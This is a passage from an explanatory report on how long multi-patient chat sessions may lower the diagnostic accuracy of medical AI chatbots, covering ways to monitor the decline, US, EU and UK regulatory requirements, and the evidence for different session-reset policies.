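A **control case** is a case with a known answer that a clinic gives to the deployed system to measure its accuracy. If a doctor types an invented patient into the chat, that patient stays in the history and might influence the next real diagnosis. Software that manages the chat can avoid this by sending the control case with a copy of the history and leaving the exchange out of the real chat. The clinic has to replace the cases regularly, because memory features or later training could make them familiar to the model. Control cases also tend to be tidier than real notes, so they measure changes in accuracy better than its true level. If the clinic ran one control case late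 in each session, it would need 250 sessions to detect a five-point fall in accuracy.

**Asking again in a fresh session.** This method tests whether the earlier patients changed the diagnosis, that is, whether f(h, x) differs from f(x). It usually doesn't require knowing the true diagnosis, because if the two answers are the same, they are both right or both wrong, and the session has not affected accuracy on that case. The fall in accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of cases in which the answers differ.

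Suppose a clinic repeats 300 late-session cases in fresh sessions, and 12 answers differ. The long sessions lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points in this sample. The clinic needs to establish the true diagnosis for only those 12 patients to find the actual figure. If the fresh answer was right in seven cases, the late-session answer in three and neither in two, the net loss was 4 in 300, or 1.3 points.

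Answers can also differ by chance, so the clinic should run some cases in two fresh sessions to see how often that happens. It also needs a rule for what counts as a difference. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same answer, but two lists of the same three diseases in a different order may not be. When the answers differ, a doctor should not assume that the one from the fresh session is correct, especially if the long session contains real information about an outbreak.

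Şenol recommends this kind of comparison but did not test it on answers. In the mathematics experiment, he tested a related measure by checking at each turn whether the model was ready to answer with and without its earlier replies. The measure only modestly separated conversations in which the model was still waiting at the end from the others. Given one conversation of each kind, it would rank them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it mostly detected delays that had already begun. This matters less for a series of unrelated patients, because the clinic wants to know whether the current answer has changed and does not have to predict a later one.

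A hospital could check for the decline by comparing accuracy on the first ten cases of each session with accuracy on cases after the fortieth, across many doctors and days. This requires no extra requests to the model, but the early and late cases may not be comparable. Urgent patients may come first, and complicated ones at the end of a clinic. Doctors also get tired and write shorter notes, which could lower accuracy in the afternoon even if every case had its own session. The analysis would need to account for at least the time of day, the type of case and the version of the model.

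**Token entropy.** A model gives every possible next token a probability, pᵢ, and entropy measures how widely it spreads them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is about 0.19 bits when one token has a probability of 97% and another has 3%, and 2 bits when four tokens have 25% each. An earlier system called ERGO treats a sudden rise in entropy as a sign of confusion and resets the conversation. Şenol did not collect the probabilities, so his results can't show whether this works. Monitoring entropy could easily miss carry-over in a medical session. After thirty harmless moles, a model that just continues the pattern might give "mole" a very high probability, so entropy would fall despite the greater risk.

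A related measure, semantic entropy, groups several replies by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. It doesn't need the model's internal probabilities, but Şenol did not test it. Replies generated from the same misleading history could also all contain the same error.

The chatbot can easily give a percentage confidence with each diagnosis. But in the periodontology study, GPT-5's confidence ratings helped predict its errors only when the questions came one at a time, so they are of little use for detecting overload.

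**Clinician review.** A second doctor can notice errors that a count of correct diagnoses would not show, such as a finding from the wrong patient or a missing warning. At five minutes per case, reviewing 250 cases takes about 21 hours. The reviewer should not know where in the session a case came from, because someone who expects late answers to be worse will tend to find more faults in them. Reviewers can also accept a plausible wrong diagnosis for the same reasons the first doctor did. Their time is probably best spent on cases where the long session and the fresh session give different answers.

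### The wait for a true diagnosis

Several of these methods depend on finding out what was wrong with the patient. A blood culture can take days and a biopsy a week or more. A cancer that the model missed may not be found for months. Many patients get better without anyone establishing a cause, and others go to a different hospital. The session is over long before the clinic has enough confirmed diagnoses to detect a decline.

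Some errors also stay hidden permanently, because the model's advice influences who gets a test. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients with a suspicious mole have melanoma, and doctors take a biopsy only when the model recommends one. The model recommends a biopsy for eight of the ten early in its sessions, but for only five late in its sessions. The laboratory confirms eight melanomas in the first group and five in the second. The clinic's records show no missed melanomas in either group, so the model's decline looks like a drop in melanoma cases.

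A clinic can correct for this by testing a random sample of the patients whom the model classified as healthy, but few patients would want an unnecessary biopsy. Control cases avoid the problem because their correct answers are known from the start. Fresh-session comparisons reduce it by identifying the few patients for whom a further test might change the conclusion.

### What regulators ask for

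Regulators in the United States and Europe increasingly want evidence of how medical AI performs after release. Their main monitoring documents define this as performance over time and across patients, and do not specifically mention performance over the course of a conversation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, but the law exempts decision support software that meets four criteria, which FDA sets out in its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026). The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information, give its recommendations to health professionals, and let them review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A chatbot that analyses photographs of moles would fail the first criterion, while one that suggests diagnoses from written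 notes might meet all four.

None of the four criteria mentions session length. The last one may still be relevant, because a doctor can check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's findings but can't see how much 39 earlier patients influenced it. This is an inference from the wording, and FDA has not announced such a position. The guidance replaced a version from 6 January. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), that version did not specifically mention artificial intelligence.

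FDA has so far mostly asked questions about monitoring. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it acknowledged that fixed benchmarks and retrospective tests are not designed to predict how a system behaves in practice. It asked companies and hospitals how they measure performance, what triggers a closer look, and how patterns of use affect performance over time. Answers to the last question could cover long chats, but the request does not mention them. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and FDA stated that the document was not guidance.

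In a separate draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends how manufacturers should describe their monitoring plans when they apply for authorisation, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. An FDA agenda lists the final version among its "B-list" topics.

These plans would affect few of the chatbots that doctors use today. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices but, as of June, apparently none that use generative AI, the type of AI behind chatbots. Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after deployment.

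The UK is still deciding on its rules. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that in a call for evidence that received 761 responses, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. The commission that ran the call published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, according to the government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The recommendations advise the government and do not themselves impose monitoring duties.

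The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit duty: Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Most AI medical devices, including much clinical decision support, count as high-risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus changed several of the Act's dates. The table follows the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

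| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| General application of the Act, including the articles on monitoring and incident reports | 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for the European Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans | 2 September 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

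Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the monitoring duty for AI in regulated products as in force since August 2026. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply to medical devices until 2028, and the rule that classifies these devices as high-risk also starts then. It is therefore unclear what manufacturers must do under the AI Act in the meantime. EU device law has its own monitoring rules, and manufacturers may add the new elements to an existing plan.

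Systems on the market before August 2028 are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date or they are intended for public authorities. A general chatbot may fall outside the duty because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions and advertising. That definition also covers the conditions of use, so the provider of a diagnostic chatbot could specify a maximum number of patients per chat.

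Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act, on monitoring and serious incidents, do not mention session length, and a provider monitoring overall performance could easily overlook a session effect. Suppose a system is right in 90% of the first fifty cases of a session and 80% of later ones. If one case in ten comes after the fiftieth, its overall accuracy is 89%. The Commission's template for monitoring plans could expose the difference if it required providers to report results by position in the session.

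## When and how should a session be reset?

The safest policy is to start a new session for each unrelated patient. This loses little, because the next diagnosis needs almost nothing from the last patient's chat. When a doctor follows one patient over several visits, however, a reset that discards earlier findings can do more harm than keeping a long history. There is very little direct evidence on resets in diagnosis. None of the medical studies described here compared different reset intervals on the same cases, so most of the support for each policy comes from other tasks or from calculation.

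### What a reset removes and what it can lose

A reset removes other patients' findings and the model's earlier answers, and it shortens the input. Since it addresses all three possible causes at once, a clinic doesn't have to know which one lowers accuracy.

A reset also removes standing instructions, any confirmed news of a local outbreak, and whatever the doctor has told the model about the current patient. Instructions and outbreak news are easy to restore because the same few sentences can open every session. Instructions may even work better at the start of a new session. In Javan and colleagues' spine-report test, scores recovered as soon as the researchers repeated the rules. The patient's findings are harder to restore because someone has to decide which still matter.

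The policies differ in what they leave in front of the model.

| Policy | Other patients' cases | The model's earlier answers | The current patient's earlier findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session for every patient | Removed | Removed | Lost unless someone re-enters them |
| Reset every ten cases | Up to nine remain | Up to nine remain | Lost at the reset |
| Restart from a summary | Remain if the summary includes them | Remain in short form | Remain if the summary includes them |
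| Remove the model's replies | Remain | Removed | Remain if the doctor typed them |
| Reset when the model's uncertainty jumps | Depends on how the software rebuilds the prompt | Removed | Remain if the rewritten prompt includes them |
| One worker per task | Removed | Removed | Only what the orchestrator passes on |
| Search with the current question only | Removed from the search, but still in the chat | Removed from the search, but still in the chat | Removed from the search, but still in the chat |

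A new chat is not a full reset if the product's memory can bring back details from old chats. Boostani and colleagues switched off ChatGPT's memory throughout their skin-lesion study. They did not do this for Gemini and Claude because they understood that neither kept memory between chats by default. Anyone repeating the study now would have to check Claude's memory setting as well.

Automatic compaction isn't a reset either, because its timing has nothing to do with where one patient ends and the next begins.

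### A fresh session for every patient

To reset a session, the doctor opens a new chat with memory off, enters the standing instructions and the case, asks any follow-up questions there, and leaves the chat after finishing with the patient. Software connected to the patient record can do the same by sending the model only the current visit's data, as Penda Health's AI Consult does.

This policy also reduces the number of input tokens the model has to process. With the case and answer lengths assumed earlier, 100 cases in one session use about 3.5 million input tokens, while 100 fresh sessions use 40,000, or 70,000 if each includes 300 tokens of instructions.

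Boostani and colleagues call a new session for each image the most conservative way to measure performance case by case. A new session keeps earlier exchanges in the chat from affecting the answer, but how many errors this would prevent is unknown without asking the same questions both in new sessions and in one continuous session.

Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, made a similar comparison using 60 yes-or-no questions about HIV drugs, their interactions and their side effects. They sent each question separately through a programming interface, and also submitted the questions in groups of 30 to a chat platform that keeps earlier prompts until someone resets it. They tested three models both ways, five times each. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the reference answers.

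| Model | Matched when the reference was "yes", single → group of 30 | Matched when the reference was "no", single → group of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% → 81% | 39% → 61% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 84% → 91% | 60% → 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% → 92% | 33% → 28% |

Llama did better when questions were grouped, Mistral did slightly worse, and Mixtral's gain and loss roughly cancelled out. The test did not consistently detect harm from grouping.

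The results are also weak evidence about correctness, because GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the reference answers. One question asked whether starting atorvastatin would raise the risk of muscle disease in a patient who takes the HIV drug bictegravir and has had muscle disease before. The reference answer was "no", because the two drugs don't interact. But atorvastatin can damage muscle on its own, and 47 of 50 answers to the plain question were "yes", which the scoring counted as wrong. Prosperi and colleagues warn that their results reflect consistency and not correctness.

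Another problem is that Llama had written some of the reference answers on the same chat platform, so its better match there may have nothing to do with the grouping.

All three models' scores did vary more between the five repeats in the grouped chats. Carry-over could cause this, because each repeat builds up its own series of answers, and the earlier ones influence the later ones. Different default settings on the two routes could also cause it.

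This policy fails mainly when a busy doctor forgets to open a new chat. The consequences are usually mild. A doctor who forgets once in twenty patients will mostly have chats that cover one patient and a few that cover two, far from a session of forty patients.

### A reset after a fixed number of cases

If starting a new chat for every patient is impractical, a clinic could reset the session after a fixed number of cases. Boostani and colleagues reset all three chatbots after every five cases. They chose this interval to keep the work manageable while staying well below the 10 to 12 similar lesions after which Gemini had begun to repeat itself.

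Resetting the session after every five lesions was a reasonable precaution, but the researchers did not test any other interval. They accept that subtle carry-over within a block remains possible. Their existing records might allow a partial check, by comparing accuracy on the first and fifth lesions of each block. This would work only if the order of the lesions was unrelated to their difficulty.

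How much accuracy does a given k protect? The only published rate of decline per question for a current type of chatbot on a long medical question set comes from Dhaimade and Henderson's periodontology examination. Their steepest estimate, for Claude Sonnet 4, was an odds ratio of 0.995 per question. With an assumed starting accuracy of 90%, or odds of 9, accuracy after m earlier cases is

9 × 0.995ᵐ / (1 + 9 × 0.995ᵐ).

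The table compares this rate with an invented, steeper one.

| Earlier cases in the session | Accuracy on the next case, ratio 0.995 | Accuracy on the next case, ratio 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| 30 | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 54.4% |

A reset policy also affects the earlier cases in each session, so average accuracy over all patients matters more than accuracy on the last case. At a ratio of 0.995, the model would make about 100 errors per 1,000 patients with a fresh session for each patient, 102 with a reset every ten cases, 107 with a reset every thirty and 126 with a reset every hundred. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding very long sessions. Shortening sessions from ten cases to one would prevent only about two more errors per 1,000 patients.

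At a ratio of 0.98, the interval between resets matters much more. Average accuracy would be about 89% with a reset every ten cases and 75% with one every hundred.

A clinic could also work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept. If accuracy may fall by at most one percentage point, from 90% to 89%, the number of earlier cases it can allow is

m = ln(8.09 / 9) / ln(r),

where 8.09 is the odds at 89% and r is the ratio per case. For r = 0.995, this gives 21 earlier cases. But the ends of the 95% interval around that ratio give anything from 13 to 106. The examination data are far too imprecise to choose k.

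The calculation also assumes that the session itself causes accuracy to fall. If the order of topics in the examination caused the fall instead, a reset would not help at any interval.

The formula describes a gradual decline, and a sudden one would call for a different reset interval. For example, resetting every five cases should prevent Gemini's repetition, but resetting every fifteen might not. In Jung and colleagues' heart-guideline assistant, most of the decline had already happened after ten exchanges, so resetting every ten might be too late.

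### One patient over several visits

A doctor who follows one patient for weeks needs the earlier findings, and resetting to an empty chat can be dangerous. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with chatbots and suicide risk in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*. They wrote five-message conversations in which a fictional person's distress gradually increases, and in eight of them the person becomes suicidal.

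They gave these eight in three formats to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. A response counted as timely if the chatbot directed the person to suitable real-world help by a point that three experts had set in advance.

| What the chatbot received | Timely help |
|---|---|
| Only the latest message, in a new chat | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| All the person's messages so far, in a new chat | 21 of 24 (87.5%) |
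| The messages one by one in a continuous chat | 12 of 24 (50.0%) |

The chatbots did worst when they saw only the latest message, because the danger was often clear only from several messages together. They did best in a new chat that contained everything the person had written and none of the chatbot's replies.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the continuous chat's poor result to the chatbots' earlier replies alone, because only the new chat included an instruction to consider all the information provided, and the two chats also differed in format in other ways. The new chat's advantage was largest for Doubao, smaller and uncertain for Gemini, and absent for ChatGPT. A doctor could first try adding the same instruction to an existing chat, which is easier than starting a new one, though the study did not test that.

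When the history is long, carrying a summary into the new session is more practical than copying every message. Laban and colleagues, who studied instructions revealed in stages, recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and starting a new chat from that summary. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, models from GPT-5 onward still lost 33% in the team's later tests, compared with 39% for older models. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks. Laban suspects that real losses could be larger, because his simulated users never changed their minds.

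The strongest evidence for replacing the history with a summary comes from *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, where accuracy was far higher with a verified summary than with the full history. When questions became easy again toward the end of a conversation, accuracy recovered with the summary but never with the full history. However, a program with exact records wrote those summaries. A clinic has no such program, and a model's own summary can be wrong.

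### How an error in a summary persists

Suppose a doctor writes that a scan is needed to rule out a clot in the lung, but the summary states that the patient has one. In the full chat, the original sentence would still be there, and the model or the doctor might detect the contradiction. After a restart, the model has only the summary, so it will treat the clot as a fact, recommend treatment for it, and repeat the error in the next summary.

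Errors also accumulate if each summary builds on the previous one. If a summary preserves a given finding correctly 98% of the time, the finding has an 82% chance of surviving ten summaries (0.98¹⁰ = 0.82). Writing each summary from the patient's record instead keeps the chance of an error in that finding at 2%.

A summary is easier to check when it has fixed fields, because an empty field is more noticeable than a missing sentence. A reasonable set for diagnosis support would be:

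- a case number, the patient's age and the reason for the visit;
- findings and test results, with dates, copied from the record;
- current medicines and allergies;
- tests that are still pending;
- diagnoses already ruled out, and the result that excluded each one;
- diagnoses still under consideration, marked as opinions.

The last field of the summary keeps an early guess by the model from being mistaken later for a finding. A clinician should check the whole summary against the record before using it, since the next diagnosis will depend on it. None of the experiments described here tested this format with doctors.

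### Removing the model's earlier replies

A less drastic option is to keep the user's messages and delete the model's answers. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real chatbot conversations about programming, mathematics, business, writing and similar subjects. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages with the full history and with four shorter versions of it. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better.

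| History the model received | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User messages, and a one-sentence summary of each earlier reply | Often better |
| Only the previous message and reply | Often about as good |
| User messages only | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

Keeping summaries or only the last exchange used about an eighth as much text as keeping the full history. Summaries helped partly because the models repeated themselves less. Their typical answer became about a quarter shorter.

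Huang and colleagues also looked for errors that spread from an earlier reply to a later one. In one example, a user asked for a program to group data by one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first, and the new program contained a bug. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged such errors in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), across 59 of the 150 conversations.

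Huang and colleagues tested whether length caused the problem by replacing all the answers before 96 of the flagged replies with unrelated text of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, none of the 96 new replies had the problem. The researchers conclude that the content of the old answers matters more than the length of the history.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test was bound to favour it. A model can't repeat a false fact from an earlier answer once that answer is deleted. The researchers also reran only replies that already had a problem, and some of those problems would probably have disappeared on a second attempt even with the original history. The test therefore shows where these particular errors came from, but not that length is harmless to accuracy in general.

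For a series of unrelated patients, a fresh session removes both the model's earlier replies and the other patients' data. Deleting only the replies removes the pattern of earlier diagnoses that a model might copy, but it leaves data such as five other patients' troponin results in the chat.

The method makes more sense with a single patient, because the doctor's messages contain the findings and the model's replies contain mostly interpretation. It fails when the doctor refers to a deleted reply, for example by asking why the model ranked the second diagnosis above the third. Keeping the latest exchange would solve most of these cases. In the conversations, 36.4% of messages needed no history at all, though nobody has counted how often this is true of a doctor's follow-up questions.

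### Resetting when uncertainty jumps

The policies so far reset at a point that someone chooses in advance. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, instead let the model's own uncertainty decide. Their system measures uncertainty as token entropy and works as follows:

1. After each reply, the software calculates the average entropy over all the tokens in it.
2. It subtracts the average for the previous reply. If the increase exceeds a threshold set for that model, it starts a reset.
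3. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one clear prompt, without its own replies.
4. A new session answers the rewritten prompt, and the conversation continues from there.

The researchers tested the system on Laban and colleagues' tasks, in which a user reveals one problem piece by piece. GPT-4o's average score was 79.2 when it received everything in one message and 51.4 when it received the pieces one at a time. With the resets, it scored 75.6. For GPT-4o-mini, the three scores were 73.8, 44.3 and 71.8.

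Any reset that gathers the pieces into one prompt might help, so these large gains don't show that entropy is a good signal. Khalid and colleagues therefore compared their trigger with resets at random moments and resets after every five pieces, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 50 questions per task. On database queries, the entropy trigger raised accuracy by 40 points and the fixed schedule by 26. But the trigger also caused 96 resets and the schedule only 44, so the larger gain could come from better timing or from more frequent resets. The comparison is fairer for commands to other software, where the trigger used the fewest resets. There, the trigger gained 12.5 points, the fixed schedule 8.5 and random resets 4.5, but with 50 questions, the four-point lead over the fixed schedule is weak evidence.

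The rewriting step can also lose information. When the task was to describe a large table, Llama's score fell slightly with resets, from 13.3 to 12.3. Khalid and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty rewriting whole tables. A patient's laboratory results often form a large table too, which is a good reason to copy them into a new session unchanged.

ERGO would need a different design for a series of patients. Its reset combines everything the user has written, so after forty cases it would put the notes on all forty patients into one prompt. The software would have to discard the notes on earlier patients instead.

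A jump in entropy is also a less suitable trigger for a reset when a session covers several patients. Within one problem, a jump may mean that the model has lost track, but between two patients it may only mean that the second case is harder. During a run of copied diagnoses, entropy could fall and never trigger a reset.

Entropy is also hard to measure in practice. OpenAI's interface gave the researchers only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which made the entropy estimates less exact, especially for short replies. A doctor using an ordinary chat app doesn't see token probabilities.

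### Separate workers and separate searches

Software that handles a list of patients can isolate them by giving each one to a separate worker agent. In Klang and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-mini kept most of its accuracy on eighty tasks with this approach but lost most of it when a single agent handled them all. The orchestrator could still attach an answer to the wrong patient, but the software could catch this if each worker had to return a case number with its answer.

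RAG assistants need a further precaution. Jung and colleagues propose searching with only the current question, though this remedy is untested. It should lose little when the question fully describes a new patient's case.

Searching works less well for short follow-ups. If a doctor asks "and if she is pregnant?", a search for those words alone won't find the right drug or disease. The software could first rewrite the question to make sense by itself, using only the current patient's messages. Resetting between patients also limits what can mislead the search, because the session then contains only those messages.

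### Who should do the resetting

Software that can detect which patient's record is open should reset the session automatically. Each time the doctor opens a different patient's record, the software can start a new session, add the standing instructions and keep memory off, and it will do this equally reliably for every patient. A doctor who resets sessions manually has to remember each of these steps in the middle of other work. The doctor may also not realize a reset is needed, because a typical chat app doesn't show how much earlier text the model is receiving, and accuracy may decline without warning.

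A general chat app usually can't tell where one patient ends and another begins. Two messages about chest pain might concern the same man or two different men. If the app reset chats automatically, it could miss a change of patient and mix two cases, or reset in the middle of a case and discard findings that the doctor thinks the model still has. The clinician therefore has to start the new chat. Starting one for each patient is a better rule for this purpose than resetting every ten cases, because the clinician doesn't have to keep count of cases.

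The clinician should also decide what carries over when the same patient returns. Software can fill in the summary from the record, but it can't reliably judge whether last month's suspected diagnosis still belongs there. The new session should show the clinician exactly what the model has received, so that they can spot a missing allergy or another patient's result before the model answers.
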